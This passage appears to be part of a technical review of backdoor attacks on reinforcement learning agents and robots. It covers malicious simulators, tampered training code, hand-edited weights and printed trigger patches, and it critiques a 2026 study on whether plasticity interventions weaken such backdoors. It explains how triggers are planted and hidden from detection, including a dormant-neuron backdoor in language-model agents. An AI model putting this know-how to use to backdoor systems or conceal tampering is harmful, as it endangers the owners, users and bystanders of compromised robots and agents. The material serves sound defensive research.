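The attacker has to alter a much larger share of the data than in TrojDRL. Ten per cent of the Hopper dataset is about 200,000 records. Even so, two standard detection methods did poorly, with average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34 across the four tasks. An F1 score of 1 means finding every poisoned record without flagging a clean one.

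### A simulator that overrides the agent

Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, while the user's code calculates the rewards. A malicious developer of such a simulator can't read or change those rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that the developer can still plant a backdoor using an attack called Daze.

The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

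- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent carries on as normal.
- If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions instead.

Suppose the lander can expect a return of 10 from its current state if it flies normally, but only 4 if its engines first fire at random for a few steps. When the trigger appears, the target action is worth 10 and every other action 4. Unlike SleeperNets, Daze does not have to offset any harm to the agent from the target action, because the action does no harm in the simulator. The action takes effect once the agent controls a real machine.

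The attack relies on the fact that a sensible policy does better than a random choice of action:

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mathcal{U}(A)}\left[Q_\pi(s,a')\right].$$

The left side is the value function of the policy $\pi$. The right side is the expected return from taking one random action from the set $A$ and then following the policy.

For tasks in which random actions are never part of an optimal policy, Daze guarantees that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal for the original task in ordinary states. As with SleeperNets, the proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, covers only optimal policies and does not establish whether the backdoor survives later training in a clean simulator.

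In tests on three simulated robots, Daze succeeded 92–99% of the time, compared with 20–66% for a version of TrojDRL and at most 8% for a version of SleeperNets. The comparison is limited because Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the other two attacks to continuous actions themselves. They also made the task fairly easy by adding an input that only signaled the trigger and by counting an action as a match if it came within 0.2 of the target, a looser tolerance than Ma and colleagues used. The results on four Atari games are more convincing because the trigger was a pattern in the image. In those games, Daze succeeded 98–100% of the time, about as often as attacks that rewrite rewards.

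An owner may struggle to notice the tampering. Engineers often add noise and random disturbances to a simulator so that the policy can cope with real hardware, and a developer could hide Daze among them. Rathbun and colleagues recommend in-house or open-source simulators, whose code the owner can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss an attack.

### Tampered training code and edited weights

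A *rollout buffer* is the part of a training program that stores a batch of experience until the algorithm learns from it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron et al., 2025; AAAI 2026) presents TrojanentRL, an attack that replaces this buffer with a malicious version. The attacker publishes the altered code, and every agent trained with it acquires the backdoor.

The buffer detects white pixels in the corner of the game image and alters the stored experience, including the rewards. The results were close to TrojDRL's on all six Atari games, with success rates of about 97–100% in three and 23–31% in the others. The main advantage for the attacker is that they never need access to the victim's machine.

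Retraining from scratch discards the backdoored weights, but if the owner uses the same code again, the buffer plants a new backdoor in the new network. An owner who suspects an agent therefore has to replace the code as well as the weights. Vyas and colleagues describe the backdoor as surviving full retraining, but this is not persistence, because the original backdoor is lost with the old weights.

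Their other attack, InfrectroRL, involves no training. The attacker takes a trained network, changes some of its weights and uploads it to a public repository under a similar name. The attack needs no data from the victim and takes only minutes of computation.

The attacker edits the weights of one neuron in the first layer so that it activates only in response to the trigger, a small pattern of pixels. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal until the network chooses the target action. On images without the trigger, the first neuron stays inactive, and the network behaves as if those few neurons had been deleted. The change is harder to notice the less the network relied on them. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss of performance, but only for a network with a single hidden layer.

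InfrectroRL succeeded at least 99% of the time in all six games, and the agents kept 85–100% of their normal performance. Two published defences failed to stop it. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, InfrectroRL agents treated with either defence still scored about −20 when the trigger appeared. Agents poisoned with TrojDRL scored 20 or more after the same treatment.

Plasticity interventions cannot affect how well this backdoor is planted, because planting it involves no training. They could affect whether it persists if the owner trains the network further. The neuron that acts as the switch is silent on ordinary inputs, so ReDo might classify it as dormant and reset it. Vyas and colleagues did not test this.

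Microsoft researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on AI agents that run on language models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), they implanted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten dormant neurons. They found that advanced AI agents can spot such edits, but that detecting them reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals. Someone who downloads a policy may not have a trustworthy copy of the original weights.

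### Backdoors in physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues also put Daze-poisoned policies on two real robots that navigate with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in front of the robot. One robot was supposed to wait at a crossing for another to pass, but with the foam in view it drove on and hit the other robot. The second poisoned robot was carrying a ball on a plate. With the foam in view, it turned sharply, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The success rates for these tasks, 92% and 93%, come from simulation. The evidence from the real robots is limited to videos and to speeds recorded in two runs per task.

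Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured attack success on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It steers with a camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser light. An attacker can place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view but cannot control the LiDAR readings. The policy therefore receives the same patch with different distance readings each time, and a backdoor that worked in simulation may not activate.

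The DGBA attack uses an image generator to produce many versions of the patch during training, so that the policy links a family of patterns to the target behaviour. The attacker poisons the moments with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these influence learning most.

| Attack on the PPO-trained robot | Reached the goal without the patch | Showed the target behaviour with it |
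|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets did far worse here than in its original simulated tests. With a single fixed patch, DGBA's success rate fell to 43.4%, which supports the idea that varying the trigger matters on real hardware. The exact percentages are less certain because Huang and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran. They describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small part of the training data, but their procedure also trains the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which requires control over training. An attacker who retrained a finished policy and republished it would have that control.

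Similar attacks work on industrial robot arms trained by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) poisoned five demonstrations used to train two commercial arms, with everyday workshop objects as triggers. The arms carried out the attacker's behaviour, such as dropping a screw, in 80% to 100% of triggered runs.

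These experiments show that an object in a room can activate a backdoor through a real camera. They provide less evidence about how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers acted as both attacker and victim.

None of these papers reports a real attack on a reinforcement learning agent. The incidents Vyas and colleagues cite involve ordinary software. In one, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a machine learning library. This shows that attackers target the kind of code TrojanentRL would exploit, but they did not plant a backdoor in a policy. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its technique either, according to Help Net Security. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because an owner whose robot crashed once would probably suspect an ordinary fault first.

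The last column of the table shows whether plasticity interventions can affect how well each backdoor takes hold.

| Route and attack | Access the attacker needs | Trigger | Strongest evidence | Can interventions affect planting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: BACKDOORL | Full control of the victim's training | Opponent stands still | Four simulated contests | Only if the attacker uses them |
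| Opponent: SCAB | Supplies a training opponent | Opponent does nothing for four steps | Atari games | Yes |
| Dataset: BAFFLE | Publishes or alters the data | Sensor values or image patch | Simulated robots and driving | Yes |
| Simulator: Daze | Supplies the simulator | Added input, image pattern or foam shape | Simulation, plus videos of two real robots | Yes |
| Training code: TrojanentRL | Supplies a software component | White pixels | Atari games | Yes |
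| Edited weights: InfrectroRL | Alters and republishes a finished network | Computed pixel pattern | Atari games | **No, bypasses training altogether** |
| Physical patch: DGBA | Control of further training | Printed floor patch | Measured on a real TurtleBot3 | Only if the attacker uses them |

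## The 2026 experiment on plasticity interventions and backdoors

In *Angel or Demon*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Ma and colleagues measured how plasticity interventions during training affect an attacker's ability to plant a backdoor. They poisoned thousands of small agents with and without interventions and compared how often the backdoors worked. No run continued with clean training after the poisoning stopped, so the experiment measures whether backdoors become established, not whether they persist.

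### Tasks, attacks and settings

The agents learned nine tasks. Four are classic control problems (CartPole, Acrobot, Pendulum and MountainCar), two are physics control tasks (Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker), and three involve controlling simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Half Cheetah).

For these tasks, Ma and colleagues designed 47 *backdoor tasks*, each pairing one or more triggers with target actions. Twenty-seven have a single trigger, such as a false rotation reading that makes Bipedal Walker drive forwards at maximum speed. The other 20 put two to four triggers into the same agent.

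They ran every backdoor task with four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR), at two stages (poisoning during initial training and poisoning after training), in eight settings (seven single interventions and a baseline with none), and with three random seeds:

$$47\times 4\times 2\times 8\times 3 = 9{,}024 \text{ runs}.$$

Another 5,640 runs used five combinations of interventions in place of the eight settings.

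All these agents used PPO with very small networks of 64 units per layer. The Lunar Lander policy has about 5,000 weights. The attacker could poison at most 0.4% of the agent's experience, which is 16 times the share that Kiourti and colleagues altered in their Atari experiments.

The attacks also differ from the published versions. All four write the target action into some of the stored transitions, as UNIDOOR does. BadRL runs without its tuned trigger, and SleeperNets uses the same reward settings in every task. An attack that does badly in this experiment might do better in its original form.

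### How well the attacks worked without interventions

| Task group | Backdoor tasks | Attack success, initial training | Attack success, after training | Benign performance, initial training | Benign performance, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 26 | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Physics control | 12 | 0.608 | 0.234 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Robots | 9 | 0.595 | 0.178 | 0.867 | 0.745 |

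Agents that had finished training were much harder to backdoor in the physics and robot tasks but slightly easier in classic control, so loss of plasticity again doesn't fully explain the results.

The attack alone did a lot of harm in the robot tasks. Clean agents averaged 0.989 across the nine tasks, while agents poisoned after training averaged 0.745 without any intervention. The interventions therefore acted on agents that the attack had already damaged.

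The robot averages also combine attacks with very different success rates. During initial training, TrojDRL succeeded 97.4% of the time and BadRL 2.5%. After training, BadRL's success rate was 0.5%, so no intervention could weaken it much further.

The 0.234 for physics control is not far above the average of about 0.13 that an agent acting at random would get. Such an agent would match the target about a quarter of the time in Lunar Lander and almost never in Bipedal Walker. Four of the nine Lunar Lander backdoor tasks also include the false "no contact" leg reading in their triggers. An agent in mid-air cannot tell this reading from a genuine one, so it can't respond to the trigger every time without also firing the same engine on clean flights.

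### Baselines that don't match

Ma and colleagues give the baseline results more than once, and the figures don't always agree.

For SleeperNets in physics control, the success rate during initial training is given as 0.620 in one place and 0.460 in another, which changes the group average from 0.608 to 0.568. The reported spread is ±0.105 both times, so one of the rates is probably a typo. The rate after training is also given as both 0.109 and 0.149, but only 0.149 fits the group average, which is 0.234 in both places.

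The robot results contain a larger discrepancy. TrojDRL's benign performance after training is 0.722 in the group results, but a separate breakdown by robot lists 0.023 for Hopper, 1.000 for Reacher and 0.340 for Half Cheetah, which average 0.454. For BadRL, the group figure is 0.833 and the average across robots is 0.488. Each robot has three backdoor tasks, so the averages should match, as they do for SleeperNets and UNIDOOR.

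If the breakdown is correct, the robots' baseline is about 0.59 rather than 0.745. The six interventions other than SAM left the robots with benign performance between 0.52 and 0.61, so they all look harmful against a baseline of 0.745, but most of that apparent harm disappears when the baseline is 0.59.

### The main result and the contrast between stages

Ma and colleagues conclude that only SAM strengthens backdoors, that the other interventions weaken them to varying degrees, and that the effects are larger after training. In their plain-language summary, they call the protection from most interventions "a slight shield". The pattern has exceptions. After training, SAM lowered attack success in classic control from 0.736 to 0.684, and weight clipping raised it in physics control from 0.234 to 0.276.

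The largest average fall in attack success was 8.84% during initial training and 17.46% after it. These are percentages of the baseline, though, and the baseline is much lower after training. Averaging the published results with equal weight for each of the nine tasks reproduces both percentages almost exactly. The same method gives the typical change in percentage points, ignoring its direction:

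| Average change across the seven interventions | Initial training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Benign task performance | 1.5 points | 7.3 points |

In absolute terms, the interventions changed attack success by about the same amount at both stages. The stages differ mostly in benign performance. Using the lower robot baseline reduces the 7.3 points to about 3.9, still more than twice the figure for initial training.

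Ma and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the network has already learned when the backdoor is introduced. During initial training, the network learns the ordinary task and the backdoor together. Neither is settled yet, so later updates overwrite much of an intervention's effect. In a finished network, the weights are already fitted to the ordinary task, and forcing in a backdoor conflicts with them. An intervention that disturbs the weights adds to this conflict, and the network has less flexibility left to repair the damage.

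This is plausible, but none of the runs tests it directly, and some additional runs are evidence against it. Ma and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in two multi-agent games with DDPG, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. In one game, layer normalisation cut attack success from 0.665 to 0.212 during initial training, but made almost no difference after training (0.405 without it, 0.417 with it). The larger effects after training may therefore be specific to PPO or to these small control tasks.

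### Why benign performance moves more

Ma and colleagues also argue that benign performance is more sensitive to interventions than attack success. Landing a spacecraft takes many coordinated decisions, which depend on a large part of the network, while a backdoor needs only a few connections. If an intervention damages both, the landing skill takes longer to recover than the backdoor, which the network can rebuild quickly even when the intervention limits how far its weights can move.

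A small number of weights were much larger in one layer of a backdoored agent than in the same layer of a clean one. This is consistent with a backdoor that relies on few connections. However, that explanation should apply at both stages, and during initial training the averages go the other way, with attack success changing by 3.5 points and benign performance by 1.5. The explanation does fit some individual tasks. During initial training, layer normalisation cut benign performance by more than 30% in Acrobot and MountainCar, probably because both give rewards so rarely that a disturbed agent has little to relearn from.

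### The control runs

An intervention might lower benign performance by harming learning, even without poisoning. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained unpoisoned agents with and without interventions. Agents with no intervention averaged 0.989, and single interventions changed this average by −0.012 to +0.002. They conclude that the larger drops in the poisoned runs come from how the interventions interact with the attack.

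That is reasonable for poisoning during initial training. But the controls cover only agents trained from scratch, and the largest drops occurred in finished agents. Ma and colleagues note that finished networks have much larger weights, so clipping changes more of them. A lander could lose some of its flying skill this way even without poisoning. Separating the two effects would require continuing to train finished agents on clean experience, with and without each intervention. Ma and colleagues report no such runs.

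The controls also show that the agents had little need for the interventions on these tasks, since they scored 0.989 and had almost no room to improve. Larger networks on longer or changing tasks, where plasticity loss significantly harms performance, could respond differently.

### What a backdoor does to the network

Ma and colleagues next compared clean and backdoored agents, both without interventions, on three measurements associated with plasticity loss. They report how much the range between the highest and lowest values grew:

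| Measurement | How they compute it | Growth of the range with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | Root mean square of the weights in all linear layers | 98.63% |
| Effective rank | Spread of the singular values in the second-to-last linear layer, divided by the layer's width | 19.16% |
| Sharpness | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, estimated by power iteration | 635.22% |

The range of sharpness became more than seven times as wide. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of triggers, which means the network has to learn the backdoor from a few unusual states with large rewards, forcing steep, local changes in the weights. They suggest that owners could watch for abnormal jumps in sharpness during training, but warn that normal values differ greatly between tasks and that other causes of such jumps are poorly understood.

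The range depends only on the two most extreme values, so a few unstable runs can produce most of the increase, and the average need not be higher. The range also tends to grow with the number of runs. If the backdoored group combined four attacks and many triggers while the clean group had neither, some of the widening would have appeared even if backdoors had no effect on the network.

Ma and colleagues compare interventions by rank instead of raw value. In each scenario they order the eight settings from 1 to 8, counting low weight magnitude, high effective rank and low sharpness as better, and then average the positions. They do this because raw sharpness differs so much between tasks that an average would mostly reflect the few tasks with the largest values. Ranks also put the three measurements on a common scale.

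Ranks don't show the size of an effect. An intervention that halves sharpness and one that lowers it by 1% both get rank 1 if each comes first in its comparison. A setting's rank also depends on which other settings are in the comparison.

Weight magnitude and effective rank are also imperfect guides to plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that each explains only part of the loss of plasticity, and *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) gives counterexamples for both. The weights of a network without nonlinear activations kept growing, but the network lost no plasticity. In a network with tanh activations, which Ma and colleagues also use, the effective rank fell at first while the error stayed the same.

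Both papers compute effective rank from a layer's outputs, whereas Ma and colleagues compute it from the layer's weights. A weight matrix can have a high effective rank even if the states the agent visits use only a few of its directions, so the weight-based measurement can miss a loss of variety in the layer's representations.

### Who controls the interventions

When an attacker poisons an agent during initial training, the owner normally still chooses the training method, so an intervention that weakens the backdoor can serve as a defence. If the attack happens after release, the attacker runs the training. *UNIDOOR* notes that this attacker can also influence the network design, though without knowing which algorithm or settings produced the agent.

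In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues accept that such an attacker can drop weight clipping or ReDo with negligible effect on the agent's performance. A method that reduces attack success in experiments therefore gives no protection if the attacker switches it off. The attacker can also switch SAM on, because it is part of the optimiser and requires no change to the network.

Ma and colleagues say that removing spectral or layer normalisation is "generally infeasible" because the agent may perform much worse or fail completely during further training, but they give no measurements to support this. Evidence from language models casts some doubt on the claim. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes removing every layer normalisation from all the GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, with only a small increase in error, although control policies may be more fragile.

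Spectral normalisation might be easier to remove. It divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, so an attacker could save the divided weights as ordinary weights. The policy would behave exactly as before, but the normalisation would no longer constrain its later training. It is an open question whether that training would stay stable.

Ma and colleagues reply that the experiment is still relevant because attackers have not known that interventions affect backdoors. To preserve the agent's ordinary performance, an attacker may keep the owner's interventions or even add new ones, without realising that these can weaken the attack.

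Their own results make this less convincing. After training, each of the six interventions other than SAM lowered both average benign performance and average attack success. An attacker who tried a run without the interventions would often see both scores improve, and would have no reason to turn them back on. The protection is more credible when an honest developer fine-tunes a downloaded agent on experience that someone else has poisoned, because the developer then decides which interventions stay on.

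## Resets and limits on weights: ReDo, Shrink and Perturb, and weight clipping

ReDo, Shrink and Perturb, and weight clipping all overwrite a network's weights while it trains. Ma and colleagues propose that a backdoor depends on a few large weights, that these methods break it, and that the backdoor and the ordinary task then compete as the network relearns them. The average results for the robots fit this explanation, but weight clipping made attacks succeed more often in the physics control tasks.

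### How each method changes the weights

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that more and more of an agent's neurons fall almost silent as training goes on. Their remedy, ReDo (for "recycling dormant neurons"), gives each neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons a score,

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

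where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's output for state $x$. A neuron of average activity scores 1. At fixed intervals, ReDo looks for neurons that score below a threshold, usually 0.1. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the agent's behaviour barely changes at first.

ReDo is meant to make dormant neurons useful again without making the agent forget what it has learned. Sokar and colleagues found that deleting dormant neurons did not hurt performance, but recycling random neurons or the most active ones instead of dormant ones made it collapse.

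A neuron that detects a trigger can look dormant. Suppose it outputs 1 on triggered states and 0 on all others, triggers appear in 0.4% of states, and the other neurons have an average activation of 0.5. Its dormancy score is then about 0.008, far below the threshold, so ReDo would reset it.

The 2026 experiment uses a slightly different version of ReDo that resets the most dormant neurons in each layer, which may include some that are still useful. The networks also use tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. These neurons can get stuck near either limit, and ReDo's score counts a stuck neuron as very active.

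Shrink and Perturb comes from image recognition. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of a set of photographs and then on all of them. It classified 51.7% of new photographs correctly, while a network that started fresh on the full set managed 56.2%. Their remedy is to shrink every weight and add noise before training continues:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p,\qquad p\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\quad 0<\lambda<1.$$

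Ma and colleagues add the weights of a freshly initialised network instead of plain noise, much like the version in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022). Ash and Adams applied the method only when new data arrived, but Ma and colleagues apply it at every network update, so small reductions add up. With $\lambda=0.999$, a weight that training never restores falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 updates.

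Weight clipping puts a hard limit on every weight. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, start the weights of layer $l$ at random values between $-s_l$ and $s_l$. After each update they apply

$$W_l \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(W_l,\,-\kappa s_l,\,\kappa s_l).$$

For a layer with 64 inputs, $s_l$ might be $1/\sqrt{64}=0.125$, and $\kappa=2$ then gives a limit of 0.25. Weights inside the limit stay as they are, so the agent can keep building on what it has learned. Elsayed and colleagues tested weight clipping on PPO agents with two layers of 64 tanh neurons, much like those in the backdoor experiment. In several robot tasks, the agents slowly got worse over long training runs without clipping but kept improving with it.

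### A backdoor that depends on one weight

Suppose a lander chooses between the target action and one alternative. It takes the target action with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the network's score for the target action minus its score for the alternative.

On an ordinary flight, twenty neurons each output 0.5 and have an outgoing weight of −0.2, so $d=-2$. Another neuron, with an outgoing weight of 4, outputs 1 when the trigger appears and 0 otherwise, so the trigger raises $d$ to 2.

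| State of the network | Target action without the trigger | Target action with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | 12% | 88% |
| Clipped at 0.25 | 12% | 15% |
| Trigger neuron reset by ReDo | 12% | 12% |
| Shrunk ten times with $\lambda=0.9$, no noise | 33% | 67% |
| Clipped at 0.25, backdoor rebuilt over 16 neurons | 12% | 88% |

Clipping cuts the weight of 4 to 0.25 and leaves the twenty small weights unchanged, so it removes most of the backdoor without affecting ordinary flight. Shrinking scales all the weights by the same factor, so the target action still scores highest when the trigger is present, but by a smaller margin. Ash and Adams prove that shrinking alone never changes which output is highest in networks that use ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) and have no constant terms. This holds for triggered states too, so in such a network only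 the noise could change which action scores highest when the trigger is present.

The last row shows why a clipped backdoor can return. If poisoning continues, training can spread the link over 16 neurons with a weight of 0.25 each, which again adds up to 4. But those 16 neurons are a quarter of a 64-neuron layer, and the lander may also need them for flying, which is the competition that Ma and colleagues describe.

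### Results at both stages

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then benign task performance, averaged over the four attacks.

| Stage and method | Classic control | Physics control | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training: none | 0.698 / 0.971 | 0.608 / 0.965 | 0.595 / 0.867 |
| ReDo | 0.689 / 0.975 | 0.595 / 0.987 | 0.500 / 0.829 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 0.696 / 0.981 | 0.576 / 0.989 | 0.479 / 0.834 |
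| Weight clipping | 0.682 / 0.967 | 0.587 / 0.984 | 0.536 / 0.899 |
| After training: none | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
| ReDo | 0.736 / 0.984 | 0.213 / 1.000 | 0.152 / 0.605 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 0.726 / 1.000 | 0.195 / 1.000 | 0.108 / 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 / 0.871 | **0.276** / 0.873 | 0.096 / 0.544 |

During initial training, the three methods made little difference outside the robot tasks. The small decreases in physics control disappear if the correct baseline is 0.568 instead of 0.608.

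After training, weight clipping had the largest effect in classic control, where it reduced both attack success and ordinary performance. Both ReDo and Shrink and Perturb had almost no effect there.

All three reduced the average attack success on robots, but the average hides large differences between the attacks:

| Attack on robots, after training | None | ReDo | Shrink and Perturb | Weight clipping |
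|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.344 | 0.454 | 0.422 | 0.344 |
| BadRL | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| SleeperNets | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| UNIDOOR | 0.264 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.034 |

None of the three interventions weakened TrojDRL, the most successful attack on these robots, and two made it succeed more often. Most of the average drop in attack success comes from UNIDOOR, the only attack that succeeded less often with ReDo.

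UNIDOOR's design could explain part of this. It lowers the false reward whenever the agent's ordinary performance suffers, so an intervention that makes the robot walk badly could weaken the attack even if it never changed the backdoor's weights. Ma and colleagues could check this by comparing the false rewards UNIDOOR gave with and without each intervention.

The losses in ordinary performance are also uncertain, because the robots' baseline may be about 0.59 instead of 0.745. If it is about 0.59, ReDo did not lower performance, Shrink and Perturb lowered it by about 0.08, and weight clipping lowered it by about 0.05.

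### Evidence that the methods break the backdoor's pathway

Ma and colleagues base their explanation partly on maps of the weights in the second layer of the policy network. A few weights are much larger in a backdoored agent than in a clean one, and clipping removes these large values. The maps don't show that the trigger's signal passes through the large weights. They also can't confirm the further claim that the neurons behind a backdoor matter little to the ordinary task, because they show connections, not how neurons respond to states.

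Some backdoors may not need large weights. Several triggers in CartPole are sensor readings far outside the normal range. A false reading of 100 multiplied by a capped weight of 0.2 is 20, enough to saturate a tanh neuron. In that case, clipping could weaken only the later connections that turn the signal into an action.

Ma and colleagues argue that clipping does little during initial training because the weights are still small, so clipping changes only a few of them, and because a network at that stage quickly relearns what it loses. In fully trained agents the weights are much larger. Comparing the two stages gives this explanation mixed support. The classic control results fit it, since clipping reduced attack success by 0.016 during initial training and by 0.132 after it.

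The first reason is doubtful. The main runs seem to have used a limit of 0.2, since their result for TrojDRL in physics control matches the 0.2 row in a separate test of different limits. The hidden layers start from orthogonal matrices scaled by $\sqrt{2}$, so a typical weight has a magnitude of $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{64}\approx 0.18$. About a quarter of the weights would then exceed the limit before training begins.

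ReDo and Shrink and Perturb fit the predicted contrast less well. On robots, ReDo cut attack success by 0.095 during initial training and by 0.026 afterwards, about 15% of the baseline each time. Shrink and Perturb cut it by 0.116 during initial training and by 0.070 afterwards. The second drop was smaller in absolute terms but a larger share of the baseline.

It is unclear whether the three methods share a mechanism. Clipping was the only intervention that left backdoored agents with smaller weights than no intervention did. Shrink and Perturb ranked worse than no intervention on weight size, even though it shrinks every weight at every update, so the random weights it adds, or regrowth during training, must have more than offset the shrinking. Deleting dormant neurons did no harm in Sokar and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear why resetting them with ReDo would force the agent to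 relearn the ordinary task.

A direct test would take a finished backdoored agent and, without further training, cap only its largest weights, then immediately measure attack success and ordinary performance. Researchers would do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen weights. If the explanation is right, capping the largest weights should damage the backdoor much more. They could then resume training, with poisoning in some runs and without it in others, and record both scores after every clip or reset. If the backdoor and ordinary behavior compete to rebuild, both scores should fall together, and then the recovery of each should hold back the other. Without poisoning, only the ordinary score should recover. Ma and colleagues report scores from the end of training, which can't distinguish a backdoor that broke and was relearned from one that never broke.

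### Does clipping mitigate attacks in the physics tasks?

After training, clipping raised average attack success in the physics tasks from 0.234 to 0.276. Ma and colleagues also ran TrojDRL in these tasks with five different limits:

| Limit on each weight | Attack success | Benign performance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 1.000 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.909 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.311 | 0.832 | 0.45 |
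| 0.3 | 0.238 | 0.897 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.249 | 0.881 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.892 | 0.39 |

The attack succeeded more often with clipping than without it at every limit. Ma and colleagues still conclude that clipping "stably mitigates" backdoor attacks, because benign performance fell. The last column combines attack success and benign performance using the harmonic mean they introduced in *UNIDOOR*, and the attacker also did better with clipping by that measure.

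These numbers support only the narrower claim that clipping made the attack more successful and easier to notice. A user who knows how well the original agent performed might spot a drop to 0.83, but one who downloads the republished version may have nothing to compare it with.

The pattern is also evidence against the idea that clipping works by shrinking the backdoor's large weights. If it did, tighter limits should weaken the attack more, but the attack succeeded most often at limits of 0.1 and 0.2. This evidence is weak because the results varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of ±0.101 without clipping and up to ±0.139 with it.

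A higher attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor became stronger. A damaged lander might fire its main engine too often on every flight, and would then match the target action more often by accident. In the main runs, benign performance fell to between 0.82 and 0.84 under the three attacks whose success rose. Under SleeperNets it stayed at 1.000, and attack success fell to 0.062. These results could mean that the backdoor gained at the expense of the ordinary task, or that the damaged agents chose the target action more often in general. To tell which, researchers would need to count how often each agent takes the target action without the trigger.

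In the main results, clipping slightly raises BadRL's success rate in the physics tasks, from 0.277 to 0.292. A further test, meant to show that an optimised trigger makes BadRL less sensitive to interventions, gives the rate under clipping as 0.202. The figures labelled as clipping in that test, for both classic control and physics, are identical to those for Shrink and Perturb in the main results, so its comparison for clipping probably uses the wrong baseline row.

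The evidence that weight clipping reduces attack success after training is good in classic control, mixed on robots and absent in physics control. For ReDo and Shrink and Perturb, the only sizeable drops in attack success are on robots.

### Resets that the experiment left out

ReDo is the only method in the experiment that resets neurons. Ma and colleagues did not test periodic resets of whole layers or networks. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposed such resets because agents rely too heavily on their earliest experience.

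These resets depend on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which some algorithms learn repeatedly. PPO does not have one, but soft actor-critic (SAC) does. Nikishin and colleagues reinitialised all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps and kept the buffer. Bordne and Biedenkapp used the same schedule in 2026. In one running task, the agent regained its earlier performance within a few thousand steps of a reset. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

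In another experiment, a new agent started with the buffer of an agent that had failed to learn its task. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the buffer held useful data that the old network could no longer learn from.

None of these papers combines resets with a poisoned buffer, so we can only infer how a full reset would affect a backdoor. The effect should depend mainly on whether poisoned experience remains in the buffer.

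If the buffer still holds poisoned transitions after a reset, the new network would probably learn the backdoor again along with the task. With 0.4% of a million stored transitions poisoned, the buffer holds 4,000 of them, and a random batch of 256 contains about one. The backdoor might come back stronger, because attacks on robots succeeded far more often during initial training than on finished agents, and a reset returns a finished agent to the start of training. AltNet, Maheshwari and colleagues' method of alternating between two networks, might not interrupt the backdoor at all, because the reset network learns from the shared buffer before it takes over and could acquire the backdoor during that time.

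A full reset should remove the backdoor if no poisoned experience remains and no more arrives, because the reset discards the old weights and nothing in the data links the trigger to the target action. The new agent might still take that action by chance.

The size of the replay buffer determines how long poisoned transitions stay in it. Nikishin and colleagues' SAC agents kept every transition, so clean experience would dilute the poisoned transitions but never replace them. Some of their image-based agents kept only the latest 100,000 transitions. If an attack ended more than 100,000 steps before a reset, those agents would have no poisoned transitions left from which to relearn the backdoor.

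Resetting only the last layers is less certain to remove the backdoor, because the earlier layers could still contain neurons that detect the trigger. Clean data gives no training signal to connect those neurons to the target action, but an attacker who resumed poisoning would have less to rebuild. For a PPO agent, a full reset means starting over, because the agent loses its ordinary skill along with the backdoor and has no stored experience from which to relearn that skill.

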